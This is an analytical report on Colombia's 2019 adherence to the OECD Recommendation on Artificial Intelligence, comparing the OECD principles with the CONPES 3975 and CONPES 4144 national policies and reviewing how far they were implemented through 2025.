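# Colombia and the OECD AI Principles: the 2019 adherence and its effects

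## What Colombia adhered to in May 2019 and what adherence means

On 22 May 2019, Colombia adhered to the Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that develops policy standards for its members and for other countries willing to follow them. The Recommendation was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD's 36 members at the time all adhered to it at the organisation's annual ministerial meeting, as did six non-members: Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania (OECD, 2019). Colombia was already in the process of joining the OECD and became a member on 28 April 2020.

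By adhering, Colombia made a political commitment to ten principles, five about how people should build and use AI and five about what governments should do. It did not sign a treaty or join the OECD. Colombian texts can be ambiguous about this because *adhesión* can mean either accepting an OECD Recommendation ("adherence" in English) or joining the OECD itself ("accession").

### The drafting and the ten principles

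According to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy agreed in May 2018 to form an informal group of more than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society, universities and the technical community. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, twice in Paris, once in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and once in Dubai. The committee turned the group's final paper into a draft of the Recommendation, approved it at a special meeting on 14–15 March 2019 and sent it to the Council, the OECD's governing body.

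The OECD's list of the group's participants, which includes outside contributors and people who helped the subgroups, has nobody from a Colombian institution. Mexico was the only Latin American country with a member, Javier Juárez Mojica, a commissioner at its telecommunications regulator who co-moderated the subgroup on what AI is. Colombia's absence is not explained by the fact that it was not yet an OECD member, since Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were not members either and had people in the group. The OECD's account of the drafting does not describe what individual countries contributed at the committee stage. Colombian officials may have commented on the draft then, but there is no sign that they did.

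The first half of the 2019 Recommendation consists of five values-based principles. Most of them concern "AI actors", meaning the organisations and individuals that play an active role in the life of an AI system, including those that only deploy or operate it.

- 1.1, inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: everyone with a stake in AI should steer it towards benefits for people and the planet, for example by reducing inequalities, including under-represented groups and protecting the natural environment.
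- 1.2, human-centred values and fairness: AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values from design to retirement, and should build in safeguards such as the capacity for a human to decide.
- 1.3, transparency and explainability: people should know when they are dealing with an AI system and be able to understand its outcome. Those it harms should get plain information on the factors and logic behind the outcome, so that they can challenge it.
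- 1.4, robustness, security and safety: systems should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. AI actors should keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable and manage risks at every phase.
- 1.5, accountability: AI actors should answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other four principles, according to their role.

The second half consists of five recommendations to governments.

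- 2.1, research and development: governments should consider long-term public investment in trustworthy AI and in open, representative datasets that respect privacy, and should encourage private investment in both.
- 2.2, a digital ecosystem: they should foster the infrastructure and the means of sharing knowledge that AI needs, and consider mechanisms such as data trusts for sharing data safely.
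- 2.3, the policy environment: they should consider controlled settings in which developers can test AI systems and scale them up, and should review their regulation and adapt it where appropriate.
- 2.4, skills and work: they should equip people to use AI and ensure a fair transition for workers, through training, support for the displaced and dialogue with employers and unions.
- 2.5, international co-operation: they should work together on the principles, on technical standards and on comparable measures of AI development.

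An Adherent, the OECD's term for a member or a non-member that has adhered, agrees to promote and implement the values-based principles, which also apply to companies and other AI actors. It also agrees to implement the recommendations to governments in its own policies, with special attention to small and medium-sized enterprises.

No item sets a deadline, spending target or minimum level, and much of the second half commits adherents to very little. Items 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3 all contain some form of "should consider". On a literal reading, a government that considered public investment in AI research and decided against it would still have followed that part of item 2.1. The OECD committee had to monitor implementation and report to the Council within five years. Adherents have no duty to report, although item 2.5 encourages governments to gather evidence of their progress. It is therefore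 hard to say when a country has failed to comply, and many ordinary digital policies can count as compliance.

### What a Recommendation binds a country to

The OECD's founding Convention provides for acts of different legal force. Article 5, which the Congreso de la República de Colombia's *Ley 1950 de 2019* (2019) reproduces in Spanish, allows the organisation to take Decisions, make Recommendations to members, and conclude agreements with members, other states and international organisations. A Decision binds all members unless it provides otherwise. Neither a Decision nor a Recommendation applies to a member that abstains from it, and a Decision binds a member only once that member has completed its own constitutional procedures.

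OECD Recommendations are not legally binding. An early 2020 edition of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) said that Recommendations have "great moral force" and that Adherents were expected to do their utmost to implement them fully. The current edition uses slightly milder wording, describing a Recommendation as a political commitment that Adherents are expected to do their best to implement. Neither edition sets a penalty for Adherents that do not act.

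Colombia's government adhered to the Recommendation on the day the Council adopted it, without going through the procedure for a treaty. To join the OECD, by contrast, it had to submit the accession agreement and the Convention to Congress, and the resulting law could take effect only after review by the Constitutional Court.

The OECD Convention provides for recommendations to members, and Colombia was not a member in May 2019. It adhered through the Recommendation's invitation to non-members. For a member, going along with a Recommendation can be close to a default, because members that do not intend to implement one usually abstain, whereas a non-member has to opt in. In that sense, Colombia's adherence was more deliberate than that of many members, though it carried no heavier obligation.

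The OECD cites its record as the reason to take such texts seriously. In its press release of 22 May 2019, it acknowledged that the AI principles were not binding but pointed to its privacy guidelines, which underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia. In an annual update on its standards, the OECD (2025) attributed their high level of implementation to evidence, adoption by consensus, and support through toolkits and periodic reviews. The OECD was assessing its own work, however, and the point about consensus applies poorly to Colombia, which was not a member in May 2019 and had no vote. Any stronger reason Colombia had than most non-members to take the Recommendation seriously probably came from the accession process.

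### Colombia's position in May 2019

Colombia's accession to the OECD was nearly complete in May 2019. The OECD had opened accession talks in May 2013, and in March 2014 Colombia submitted a memorandum stating its position on about 250 OECD legal instruments, according to the OECD's (2020) timeline. Twenty-three committees then reviewed Colombian law and policy, including one on the digital economy, the field of the committee that later proposed the AI Recommendation. The members invited Colombia to join in May 2018, and on 30 May President Juan Manuel Santos and the OECD's Secretary-General, Angel Gurría, signed the accession agreement in Paris.

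Colombia signed the accession agreement and Congress approved it through Law 1950 of 8 January 2019, but under the Convention a country becomes a member only when it deposits its instrument of accession with the French government. Colombia did so on 28 April 2020 and became the 37th member, as a second notice by the OECD (2020) confirmed. When Colombia adhered to the Recommendation, it had held an invitation for a year and was eleven months from membership.

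In its accession agreement, Colombia accepted, with listed reservations and delays, all OECD legal instruments in force at the time of the invitation. For instruments the OECD adopted between the invitation and the deposit, the Colombian Congress's law records a separate undertaking that Colombia would state its position within three months of adoption. The OECD adopted the AI Recommendation in that interval, so Colombia had until about 22 August 2019 to respond, and it did so on the day of adoption.

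This undertaking did not oblige Colombia to accept the Recommendation. In its 2014 memorandum, Colombia had been free to accept an instrument, reject it, accept it with a reservation or ask for time, and it asked for time on several chemicals and waste standards, in some cases until the end of 2020. But it could not ignore the new Recommendation, as a non-member without an accession agreement could have. Refusing a flagship text while waiting to join would have been awkward, and accepting this one was easy because it was not binding. Costa Rica, also a candidate for membership, adhered on the same day. So did Argentina, Brazil, Peru and Romania, none of which has joined the OECD since. Adherence therefore also appealed to governments without an accession agreement.

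The Colombian government gave other reasons for adhering. Its communiqué, which Ámbito Jurídico published as *Colombia se adhiere a acuerdo sobre Inteligencia Artificial ante los países*, called the Recommendation a useful framework for designing public policy on AI. Jehudi Castro Sierra, the vice-minister for the digital economy at the Ministry of Information Technologies and Communications (MinTIC), said that adherence reaffirmed the aim of making Colombia a pioneer in the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", a popular label for AI and related technologies. He represented Colombia at the Paris meeting with José Manuel Restrepo, the minister of commerce, industry and tourism, and Gloria Alonso, the director of the National Planning Department (DNP), which drafts national policy documents.

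The communiqué presented the adherence alongside other domestic initiatives. On 30 April 2019, a Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, an initiative of the World Economic Forum, had opened in Medellín with AI among its priorities. President Iván Duque had also announced a public policy to determine the training, participants and regulation that the new technologies required. The communiqué does not mention the pending accession or the three-month undertaking. Any influence they had on the decision is therefore a matter of inference, and the government may well have adhered to the principles for the reasons it stated.

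### What membership changed

Colombia's commitment stayed the same when it joined the OECD, but it is now listed as a member rather than a non-member Adherent. The list in the early 2020 edition includes Colombia among eight non-members, the original six plus Malta and Ukraine. A report to the Council by the OECD (2024) lists eight non-member Adherents as of December 2023: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. Colombia and Costa Rica were by then counted among the 38 members. Saudi Arabia's adherence in June 2025 brought the number of non-member Adherents to ten, according to Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025).

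The accession agreement's blanket acceptance of OECD instruments covered only those in force in May 2018, so Colombia's commitment on AI still seems to rest on its own adherence in May 2019. Membership gave Colombia a vote in the Council, including on changes to the Recommendation, and the right to stay outside a change by abstaining. Its earlier arrangements for sitting in some OECD bodies as a non-member lapsed, and it then sat in them as a member.

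### The revisions of 2023 and 2024

The Council has since changed the text twice. On 8 November 2023 it replaced the 2019 definition of an AI system, which covered machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives defined by humans. Under the new definition, the objectives may be explicit or implicit, the system infers from its input how to generate outputs, and those outputs include "content". The addition of "content" extends the definition to generative AI, which writes text or makes images. The new definition also allows for systems that keep adapting after deployment.

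The revision of 3 May 2024 made more changes to the principles, although the report behind it had found the Recommendation fit for purpose overall. Item 1.2 now covers misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI, as well as deliberate and accidental misuse. Under item 1.4, people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. Traceability and risk management moved from item 1.4 to item 1.5 (accountability), which now also includes responsible business conduct. Item 1.1 now explicitly mentions environmental sustainability, and under item 2.3 governments should make their AI rules work together across borders.

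Some changes made the text less demanding. The 2019 version of item 1.3 tied the right to challenge an outcome to plain information on the factors and logic behind it. In the current version, AI actors should provide that kind of information "where feasible and useful", and the item on challenging an output no longer specifies what the information must contain. The reporting requirement is also looser. After a first report within five years of the revision, the committee has to report only once every ten years.

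The Recommendation has no clause on whether an adherence automatically extends to a revised text, but the OECD's practice suggests that it does. Its 2024 report still counted Argentina, Brazil, Peru and Romania as Adherents in December 2023, a month after the new definition, and nothing in the 2025 total of ten non-members suggests that any dropped out after the larger revision. These counts are weak evidence, however, of what those governments think they have agreed to.

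The question hardly arises for Colombia, because it was a member by the time of both revisions, and Digital Policy Alert's *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists it among the countries behind the 2024 text. The original wording still matters for reading Colombian documents written before the revisions. CONPES's *Política Nacional para la Transformación Digital e Inteligencia Artificial* (2019), the national policy on digital transformation and AI known as CONPES 3975, dates from 8 November 2019. That was exactly four years before the first revision, so the policy could draw only on the original ten principles.

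## How CONPES 3975 used the OECD principles

### What the policy contains

CONPES 3975 is mainly a policy on digital transformation, and it treats AI as one of the most important technologies for speeding it up. The DNP, MinTIC and the president's administrative department drafted it for the National Council of Economic and Social Policy (CONPES), a council of ministers under the president. CONPES documents are not laws, and Camacho Gutiérrez (2022), in a report for the Colombian digital-rights organisation Fundación Karisma, classed them as soft law. They lack the form of ordinary administrative rules, but public bodies are accountable for the targets in them and citizens can demand an account of the results.

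The policy has four objectives: to lower the barriers that keep companies and public bodies from using digital technology, to create conditions for digital innovation, to strengthen people's skills, and to prepare Colombia for the economic and social changes that AI brings. Under these objectives, CONPES approved 14 lines of action containing 63 actions. Line 13, on the conditions for developing AI, has 20 actions, each with a responsible body, a start date and an end date. The last actions were due to finish in December 2022, with a closing report in June 2023, although the drafters' summary says the policy runs for five years.

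The government put the total cost at about 121,619 million pesos. The education ministry's share was 55,424 million and MinTIC's was 40,239 million, together nearly four fifths of the total. Another 15,272 million was for the tax and customs authority, whose projects included electronic invoicing. The cost table divides the money by public body and year but not by line of action, so it has no separate figure for AI. The amounts were only indicative. Each body had to fund its share from its own budget, and meeting the targets depended on funds being available. About a fifth of the total was for 2019, which had less than eight weeks left when the policy was approved, so it probably included spending the bodies had already planned.

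Valencia Grajales, Marín Galeano and Ortiz-Clavijo (2025), in *National Artificial Intelligence Policy*, compared CONPES 3975 with CONPES 4144, the 2025 policy specifically on AI. They found that the newer policy invests significantly more and plans further ahead, to 2030.

### Where the OECD text appears

The drafters used the OECD Recommendation in their diagnosis of Colombia's problems, in their conceptual framework and in line of action 13.

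The diagnosis in CONPES 3975 includes a heading on "insufficient implementation" of the OECD's AI principles. Under it, CONPES 3975 acknowledges that Colombia had adhered to the principles but had not implemented them, because they dated only from May 2019. The country also had no specific regulation or measurement under way. According to the document, this was slowing innovation and keeping Colombia from the economic and social benefits of AI.

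The admission is valuable because the government itself distinguished adhering to the principles from implementing them. The claim about slower innovation is much weaker. Colombia had adhered less than six months earlier, and CONPES 3975 gives no evidence that the lack of implementation had slowed anything. The figures around the claim are about other matters. One is an estimate that AI could bring Colombia growth of at least 4.5% of GDP a year for ten years. Another is an index of readiness for automation by *The Economist* and the engineering company ABB, which ranked Colombia 19th out of 25 countries. CONPES 3975 dates that index to 2017, two years before the OECD principles existed. It also describes the failure to implement the principles as a lost economic opportunity, and does not discuss what that failure might mean for people harmed by an AI system.

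The conceptual framework includes 14 "principles for the development of AI in Colombia". In introducing them, CONPES 3975 cites the Recommendation and promises to foster innovation and trust in AI while ensuring respect for human rights and democratic values. This sentence is close to a translation of one in the OECD's background note, but it omits the middle phrase, "by promoting the responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI". "Responsible stewardship" is the OECD's name for what its five values-based principles describe, so the omission removes the reference to those principles.

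The Recommendation matters most in practice in two actions under line 13. Action 1 required MinTIC and the Presidency to design an ethical framework for AI systems in Colombia between January and November 2020, "following the OECD principles" as well as the country's own. The framework had to cover at least justice, transparency, freedom, responsibility, inclusion and the role of human rights, and to address separately the ethics of data, of algorithms and of the people who build and deploy the technology. MinTIC and the Presidency also had to plan working groups with scientists and academics, and to set out specific mechanisms for implementing each principle. As written, the requirement for specific mechanisms was more demanding than the Recommendation, which leaves the choice of mechanisms open.

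Action 20 gave the DNP from February to December 2020 to develop a plan for tracking how Colombia implemented the Recommendation and other international standards on AI. The plan would include assessing Colombia's participation in OECD.AI, the OECD's AI policy observatory, as a way to show the policy to other countries. The observatory had not yet opened when CONPES approved the policy. The action refers to the recommendations of the OECD's "Artificial Intelligence Council", but no such body exists, and the Recommendation comes from the OECD Council. The error has no practical effect, but it suggests haste or limited knowledge of the Recommendation.

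The DNP could complete action 20 by producing a tracking plan, without implementing any of the principles. The action also seems to have had a lower priority than the ethical framework. The policy ends with a list of formal requests to individual public bodies, which includes a request to MinTIC for the ethical framework but none to the DNP for the tracking plan. The council approved the tracking plan only as part of the overall action plan.

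### Colombia's 14 principles and the OECD's ten

The drafters did not indicate which OECD item, if any, lay behind each Colombian principle, so the matches below rest on content alone.

| Colombian principle | Closest OECD item | How close |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Creating an AI market | None | The OECD encourages innovation and competition but does not ask governments to create a market |
| 2. Priority for market-creating innovations | None | No OECD item favours this type of innovation |
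| 3. Evidence and impact measures for regulation | 2.3, policy environment | Partial: both want rules that allow innovation, but only Colombia asks for evidence that the state needs to intervene |
| 4. Regulatory experiments | 2.3, policy environment; 1.4, risk management | Close |
| 5. Accessible data infrastructure | 2.1, research and datasets; 2.2, digital ecosystem | Close |
| 6. The AI market as a source of equity and inclusion | 1.1, inclusive growth | Partial: the aim is similar, but Colombia pursues it through the market |
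| 7. Ethical framework and security | 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4; loosely 1.5 | Partial: Colombia names values and leaves their content for later |
| 8. Credible commitments based on consensus | None | The Recommendation's preamble mentions a stable policy environment |
| 9. Experiments in talent policy | 2.4, skills and work | Close |
| 10. Universities and academic research | 2.1, research | Partial: Colombia ties research to building the market |
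| 11. Attracting international talent | 2.5, international co-operation | Loose: the OECD wants shared expertise, while Colombia wants to recruit experts |
| 12. Evidence-based policy on the future of work | 2.4, skills and work | Close |
| 13. The state as facilitator and user of AI | 2.2 and 2.3 | Partial: no OECD item asks the state to become a major user |
| 14. Continuous access to international knowledge | 2.5, international co-operation | Close on exchanging knowledge, but without technical standards or shared measures |

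Most of the close matches are with the OECD's recommendations to governments. These matches do not prove that Colombia borrowed from the OECD, because Colombian policy already contained similar ideas. For example, Principle 5 says the country should "keep developing" its data infrastructure, and Colombia had approved a national big data policy, CONPES 3920, in 2018, a year before the Recommendation.

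CONPES 3975 covers the values-based principles in less detail. Most of them appear in its principle 7 as a list of ethical challenges that the state should address: justice, freedom, non-discrimination, transparency, responsible design, security, privacy and the role of human rights. The government would discuss and develop these with companies and academic experts. The list gives only a word or phrase for each value, whereas the OECD's items include some explanation. Under OECD item 1.3, for instance, a person harmed by an AI system's output should be able to challenge it. None of the 14 principles in CONPES 3975 includes this or mentions the traceability of decisions, the capacity for a human to decide or the protection of the natural environment. Principle 7 also doesn't list accountability separately, although the ethical framework under action 1 had to cover responsibility.

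The two sets of principles also differ in whom they address. Most of the OECD's values-based principles are for AI actors, including companies, while the Colombian principles are about what the country, its government and its regulators should do. Principle 4 mentions risk-based governance in the private sector, but only as something to be promoted there. This focus is natural in a plan for public bodies, but Colombia did not address the part of the Recommendation most relevant to companies until the ethical framework.

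Some actions in line 13 cover more of the OECD's topics than the 14 principles do. Action 2 required MinTIC to write standards for inclusive AI systems and to identify groups in Colombia that AI could marginalise. Action 3 called for a cybersecurity policy to protect users from threats such as adversarial machine learning, in which an attacker manipulates a system's inputs or data to make it fail. Action 10 was a national study of how AI would affect the labour market. None of the three cites the OECD.

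Action 19, on guidelines for data trusts or data commons, is the action most likely to have borrowed from the OECD principles without acknowledgment. In a data trust, a trustee manages data on behalf of others. It is the only data-sharing mechanism that item 2.2 of the principles mentions by name. But CONPES 3975 told MinTIC to consider models from other countries in general, so the idea may have come from elsewhere.

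### Omissions and changes

CONPES 3975 summarises the Recommendation in two footnotes. One lists all five values-based principles. The other lists four of the five recommendations to governments (research investment, the digital ecosystem, the policy environment, and skills and work) but omits the one on international co-operation, so the footnotes cover only nine of the Recommendation's ten items. The omission was probably an oversight, since international co-operation appears in many other parts of the policy. Principle 14 is about learning from other countries, action 20 concerns the OECD, and action 16 would create a council of international experts to advise the government.

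CONPES 3975 also defines AI differently from the OECD. It calls AI a field of computing that solves cognitive problems commonly associated with human intelligence, while the OECD defines an AI system. The difference is surprising because CONPES 3975 uses the OECD's account of digital transformation.

A definition of the field of AI is enough for promoting research or training. It is less useful for deciding which products have to meet a standard, because people deploy and audit particular systems and can ask who is accountable for them. Several of the policy's actions, including the ethical framework and the inclusion standards, apply to "AI systems", which the policy does not define. Whoever carried out those actions would have to decide what the term covered.

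The arrangements for research funding are also weak. Under action 6, Colciencias, then the government's science agency, had to offer a permanent line of funding for AI research and development by June 2020. It was also responsible for a plan to transfer knowledge from science to companies, a scheme to attract foreign experts and a public list of Colombians with relevant doctorates. Yet the cost table has a dash for Colciencias in every year.

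The dash does not prove there was no money. The commerce ministry, which also had several actions to carry out, has dashes too, so the drafters may have assumed that these bodies would use their existing budgets. But the dash leaves AI research without a commitment of a specific amount. This is still compatible with item 2.1, which is loosely worded.

### Whether Colombia "adopted" the principles

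Universidad Externado's *Inteligencia Artificial en Colombia* (2025), an infographic on CONPES 4144, lists the OECD Recommendation under "legal framework" as one of the international recommendations that Colombia "has adopted". This is correct if "adopted" means that Colombia adhered to the Recommendation, although the Recommendation is not legally binding. "Adopted" would be too strong a word for what CONPES 3975 did with the principles.

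CONPES 3975 cited nine of the OECD's ten principles and recommendations in its footnotes, but these citations did not commit anyone to act. It copied one OECD sentence about the purpose of the Recommendation but left out the reference to responsible stewardship. Its own principles on data, regulatory experiments, skills and international exchange can reasonably be read as adaptations of the OECD's recommendations to governments, although some of these ideas were older. It largely left the values-based principles to the ethical framework, which did not yet exist.

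Delegation was defensible because the Recommendation was less than six months old and CONPES 3975 aimed to involve companies and academics in developing the ethical principles. But it meant that in November 2019 the main practical effect of the values-based principles was an instruction to write another document. Whether they would affect how people built or used AI in Colombia depended on what MinTIC and the Presidency produced and whether anyone had to follow it.

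### The emphasis on creating a market

The policy's emphasis on creating a market for AI can be criticized for putting commercial development ahead of people's rights. This criticism has considerable support in the text. Seven of the 14 principles, including those on inclusion and on universities, refer to creating or developing an AI market or market-creating innovations. Only principle 5, on data protection, and principle 7 explicitly mention rights. Principle 12 also includes a promise of real protection for workers whose jobs AI affects.

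CONPES 3975 accepted that AI could deepen social differences and inequality, and said the government would try to balance the need to protect Colombians against the danger of excessive regulation. Rules introduced too early can keep small companies out of a market, and Colombia had little AI market to regulate. About 88% of the 3,011 companies in a 2017 MinTIC survey did not use AI. The preamble to the OECD Recommendation likewise mentions preserving economic incentives to innovate and making trustworthiness a competitive advantage.

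The policy nevertheless seems to favour the market. Principle 3 requires any regulation that affects AI development to come with evidence that the state needs to intervene, but nothing in the policy requires evidence that an unregulated use of AI is safe. Action 17 required the DNP to report on whether existing rules harmed the growth of the AI market and to suggest changes, but no action required a review of whether those rules protected people well enough. The closest is an instruction under line of action 2 for MinTIC to propose updated rules on new technologies that would also reduce their risks, though the policy mentions only the private sector as a source of comments on the drafts. The OECD, by contrast, usually describes the AI it wants governments to promote as "trustworthy".

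The decision to handle most of the values through an ethical framework adds to this problem, since ethical guidance does not give people enforceable rights. Castaño, a legal scholar whom Camacho Gutiérrez quotes, argued in 2021 that the main practical problems with digital ethics come from confusion over its non-binding nature. A regional organisation similarly commented on a draft of the framework that ethical recommendations differ from the legal duties that follow from human rights and the rule of law. *The Colombian case*, a paper on the framework, is more favourable. It describes Colombia's approach as collaborative governance that promotes ethical AI, but it too concludes that practical implementation needs to go further.

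Camacho Gutiérrez criticised how officials developed the AI documents that CONPES 3975 called for, and who had a say in them. She found that officials mostly justified the drafts by pointing to CONPES 3975 or to existing laws, without explaining which Colombian problem each draft would solve. CONPES 3975 could not supply that explanation, because its diagnosis has plenty of evidence on companies' use of technology and some on the labour market, but does not examine the effects of any AI system already operating in Colombia.

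She also interviewed a dozen people from universities, companies, civil society and government. Those outside government said that the drafts lacked local context, and some interviewees contrasted Colombia's high places in international AI rankings with its digital divide and its inequalities in education and income. The sample is small, and she and her colleagues had taken part in the consultations, but other organisations made similar criticisms in written comments. A Colombian health organisation argued that the country should collectively define its own model instead of adapting international principles. A robotics centre wanted Colombian society to choose the principles according to its needs, so following the OECD more closely would not have been enough for these critics.

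## What was carried out in Colombia after 2019

Between 2020 and 2024, Colombia implemented the OECD AI Principles mostly by issuing texts that contained them. Some of its measures also made a particular body responsible for applying them. There is very little evidence that people built or used AI systems differently as a result, partly because no public body was measuring this.

### The ethical framework

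CONPES 3975 gave MinTIC and the Presidency until November 2020 to design an ethical framework for AI. *Marco ético para la inteligencia artificial en Colombia* (Guío Español, 2020) came out in August 2020 as a draft for discussion. Armando Guío Español was an affiliate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and a consultant to CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America. CAF commissioned the draft for the Presidency's office for economic affairs and digital transformation. The draft did not represent the official views of the government or of CAF.

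The final version of Colombia's ethical framework for artificial intelligence came out in March 2021, four months late, according to CONPES's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), known as CONPES 4144. The library record of an English translation, Consejería Presidencial para Asuntos Económicos y Transformación Digital's *Ethical Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Colombia* (2020), has an earlier date, possibly the draft's. Camacho Gutiérrez credits the final version to Guío Español and three others, and lists the Presidency as publisher.

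In the draft, Guío Español advised the government to study existing international principles, choose those that met Colombia's needs and work out what each would mean there. He mentioned the OECD as one of the organisations that had already raised these themes, but he based his approach on the "data ethics" of the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo, which covers the moral problems of data, algorithms and the practices around them. His account of the risks drew on the French data protection authority and the World Wide Web Foundation.

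The final framework has nine principles: transparency and explanation, privacy, human control of an AI system's decisions, security, responsibility, non-discrimination, inclusion, the prevailing rights of children and adolescents, and social benefit. They touch on all five of the OECD's values-based principles and match them much more closely than CONPES 3975 does. Inclusion and social benefit correspond to item 1.1, privacy, human control and non-discrimination to item 1.2, transparency to item 1.3, security to item 1.4, and responsibility to item 1.5. The principle on children has no OECD counterpart and reflects the Colombian constitution, under which children's rights prevail over those of others.

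The framework also contains tools for putting the principles into practice. Bogotá's health department highlighted two of the framework's recommendations (Secretaría Distrital de Salud de Bogotá, 2023). The first is to teach AI ethics to everyone involved with an algorithm, from designers to ordinary citizens. The second, which is close to the OECD's item 1.4, is to inspect and monitor an AI system continuously so that people can understand its behaviour, with priority for reliability, safety and robustness.

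Guío Español wanted the framework to apply to companies as well as public bodies, as the OECD's values-based principles do. He accepted that a framework this broad could name mechanisms but could not specify who in each organisation should apply them or how, so each organisation would have to develop its own version. At least as drafted, then, the framework did not reach the second level.

Some of its content later gained more force. According to a summary by the Universidad de los Andes, Presidential Directive 03 of 2021 told national executive bodies to document decisions, manage risks and ensure transparency in their AI projects. The government repeated these guidelines in Decree 1263 of 2022, along with some of the framework's mechanisms. Under the decree, public bodies should assess whether AI suits the task, take ethical recommendations into account, analyse the risks and train their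 staff. The decree cites CONPES 3975 among its grounds, according to the text on the website of Función Pública, the civil service department. This is the clearest link before 2025 between the OECD Recommendation and duties for particular bodies, although it is indirect and does not cover private companies.

Very little is known about how people used the framework. CONPES acknowledged in 2025 that Colombia had no tools to encourage, verify or measure the use of its mechanisms. The Constitutional Court's ruling *Sentencia T-067/25* (2025) cites research that found at least 111 automated decision systems in pilot or in operation in public bodies. It is not known how many of their developers had consulted the framework.

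### Guidance before law

The main complaint about the framework has been that it is not binding. *La necesidad de un marco ético y legal obligatorio* (2023), an article by a law researcher at the Universidad Autónoma del Cauca, argues for a mandatory ethical and legal framework for AI and algorithms. The Constitutional Court also noted in 2025 that Colombia had no binding national rules on how public bodies use such tools or how transparent they must be.

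Guío Español had argued for starting with ethical guidance. In his view, it disrupts innovation less than regulation does, lets a society agree on limits while the technology is still changing, and leaves time to gather evidence that might justify regulation later. He expected any later rules to build on this guidance and did not see it as a permanent substitute for law.

This was a reasonable position in 2020, when few Colombian companies used AI. But it depended on someone gathering the evidence, and four years after the framework came out, the government still had no way to check whether anyone applied it. Colombia therefore lacked much of the information needed to judge whether its lighter rules were enough. The framework was also dated, since it came out before generative AI became widespread.

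### The other actions of CONPES 3975

The closing report on CONPES 3975 was due in June 2023, but it is unclear whether the government published one. The review of the policy in CONPES 4144 gives the number of AI actions and the year they ended, but not how many the responsible bodies completed, so the results have to be pieced together.

It is also unclear whether the DNP produced its plan for tracking how Colombia implemented the OECD Recommendation. If it did, the plan does not seem to have led to a working system. CONPES wrote in 2025 that the country's mechanisms for verifying compliance with its AI ethics commitments, including the OECD principles, were insufficient. This is probably the programme's most important failure, because the plan was the only action aimed specifically at checking whether Colombia was doing what it had agreed to do.

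Colombia made more progress on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision and sometimes under relaxed rules. Directive 03 encouraged them, and by 2025 CONPES counted regulatory experimentation among the areas where Colombia already had a legal framework. This is implementation at the first level and possibly the second, but it does not show that any developer tested an AI system in a sandbox and changed it as a result.

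MinTIC was supposed to write guidelines on data trusts, but it is unclear whether it did. Through Decree 1389 of 2022, the government set up a governance model for the state's data infrastructure, which served part of the same purpose but is not a data trust. In 2025, CONPES found that Colombia still had too little good, representative data for developing AI.

No result is known for the national study of AI and jobs either. The closest equivalent was a mission of ten international AI experts that worked on talent, work and sustainability in 2021 and 2022. One of its three projects was a policy laboratory on gender and the future of work. The mission resembles the council of international experts that CONPES 3975 had also ordered, though CONPES 4144 presents the mission as a separate step. CONPES 4144 again includes a line of action on monitoring the jobs that AI displaces.

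Other parts of the policy produced texts that had little to do with the OECD principles. MinTIC's *Plan de Fomento Conpes 3975 de 2022* (2022), for example, is about training officials and encouraging a culture of innovation in government. Because CONPES 3975 overlapped only partly with the OECD principles, even a high completion rate for the policy would not have shown how far Colombia had implemented the Recommendation.

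### CONPES 4144

CONPES approved its second AI policy on 14 February 2025, under President Gustavo Petro. In it, the council called the earlier policy, CONPES 3975, a significant advance and a milestone, but found that Colombia still had little capacity to research, develop and adopt AI ethically and sustainably. It also noted that CONPES 3975 had not specifically addressed AI governance. Some criticism was to be expected, since a different administration was assessing the policy and had to justify a new programme. On verification, however, the government admitted a gap that it had done nothing to close since 2022.

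CONPES cites the 2023 Latin American AI index, in which Colombia scored about 73 out of 100 for governance and 35 for research, development and adoption. It attributes Colombia's good results on governance mainly to existing legal frameworks in areas such as data protection and cybersecurity. CONPES also cites an index on responsible AI, in which Colombia came 48th out of 138 countries. Rankings that give credit for having laws and policies can overstate a country's progress in practice.

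CONPES 4144 has 106 actions running to 2030 and an indicative cost of 479,273 million pesos. That is nearly four times the total for CONPES 3975, without adjusting for inflation. However, CONPES 4144 covers a longer period, and the CONPES 3975 total was for digital transformation in general.

The new policy takes its definition of an AI system from the OECD's revised text. CONPES left out the OECD's sentence on autonomy and adapting after deployment, but the new policy at least defines the term, which CONPES 3975 did not. CONPES also describes the OECD principles as one of the most relevant ethical frameworks, but its summary of them carelessly combines accountability, national policies and international co-operation into a single fifth principle.

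CONPES took its concept of ethics from the 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence by UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. That text describes ethics as a continuing reflection on values that helps societies decide whether to accept or reject an AI technology, with human dignity, well-being and the prevention of harm as reference points. The option of rejection is a difference in emphasis from the OECD Recommendation, which is largely about promoting trustworthy AI. CONPES also used the United States' standards institute's definition of risk and took ideas from the European Commission. By 2025 the OECD was one of several sources for Colombian policy, and it is often impossible to tell which source led to a given action. For instance, both the OECD and UNESCO texts include environmental sustainability.

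One line of action in CONPES 4144 is meant to create ways of verifying that organisations apply ethical principles, but none of its three actions is a verification tool. They are ethical rules or guidelines for national public bodies in 2025, a guide for companies and universities in the same year, and a strategy for involving local governments between 2028 and 2030. The closest thing to a verification tool is under another line of action, where the Presidency has to design a governance model that includes monitoring the policy's ethical impact. There is some risk that Colombia will again respond to a lack of verification by writing more guidance.

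### The guide for public bodies and the AI bills

Presidencia de la República has since published guidance for national public bodies that develop or use AI, which seems to carry out the first of the three actions. The guide, *Uso responsable de la IA*, is undated but cites sources from 2025. MinTIC hosts it and contributed to it, but the credits list the Presidency's digital transformation team as its authors.

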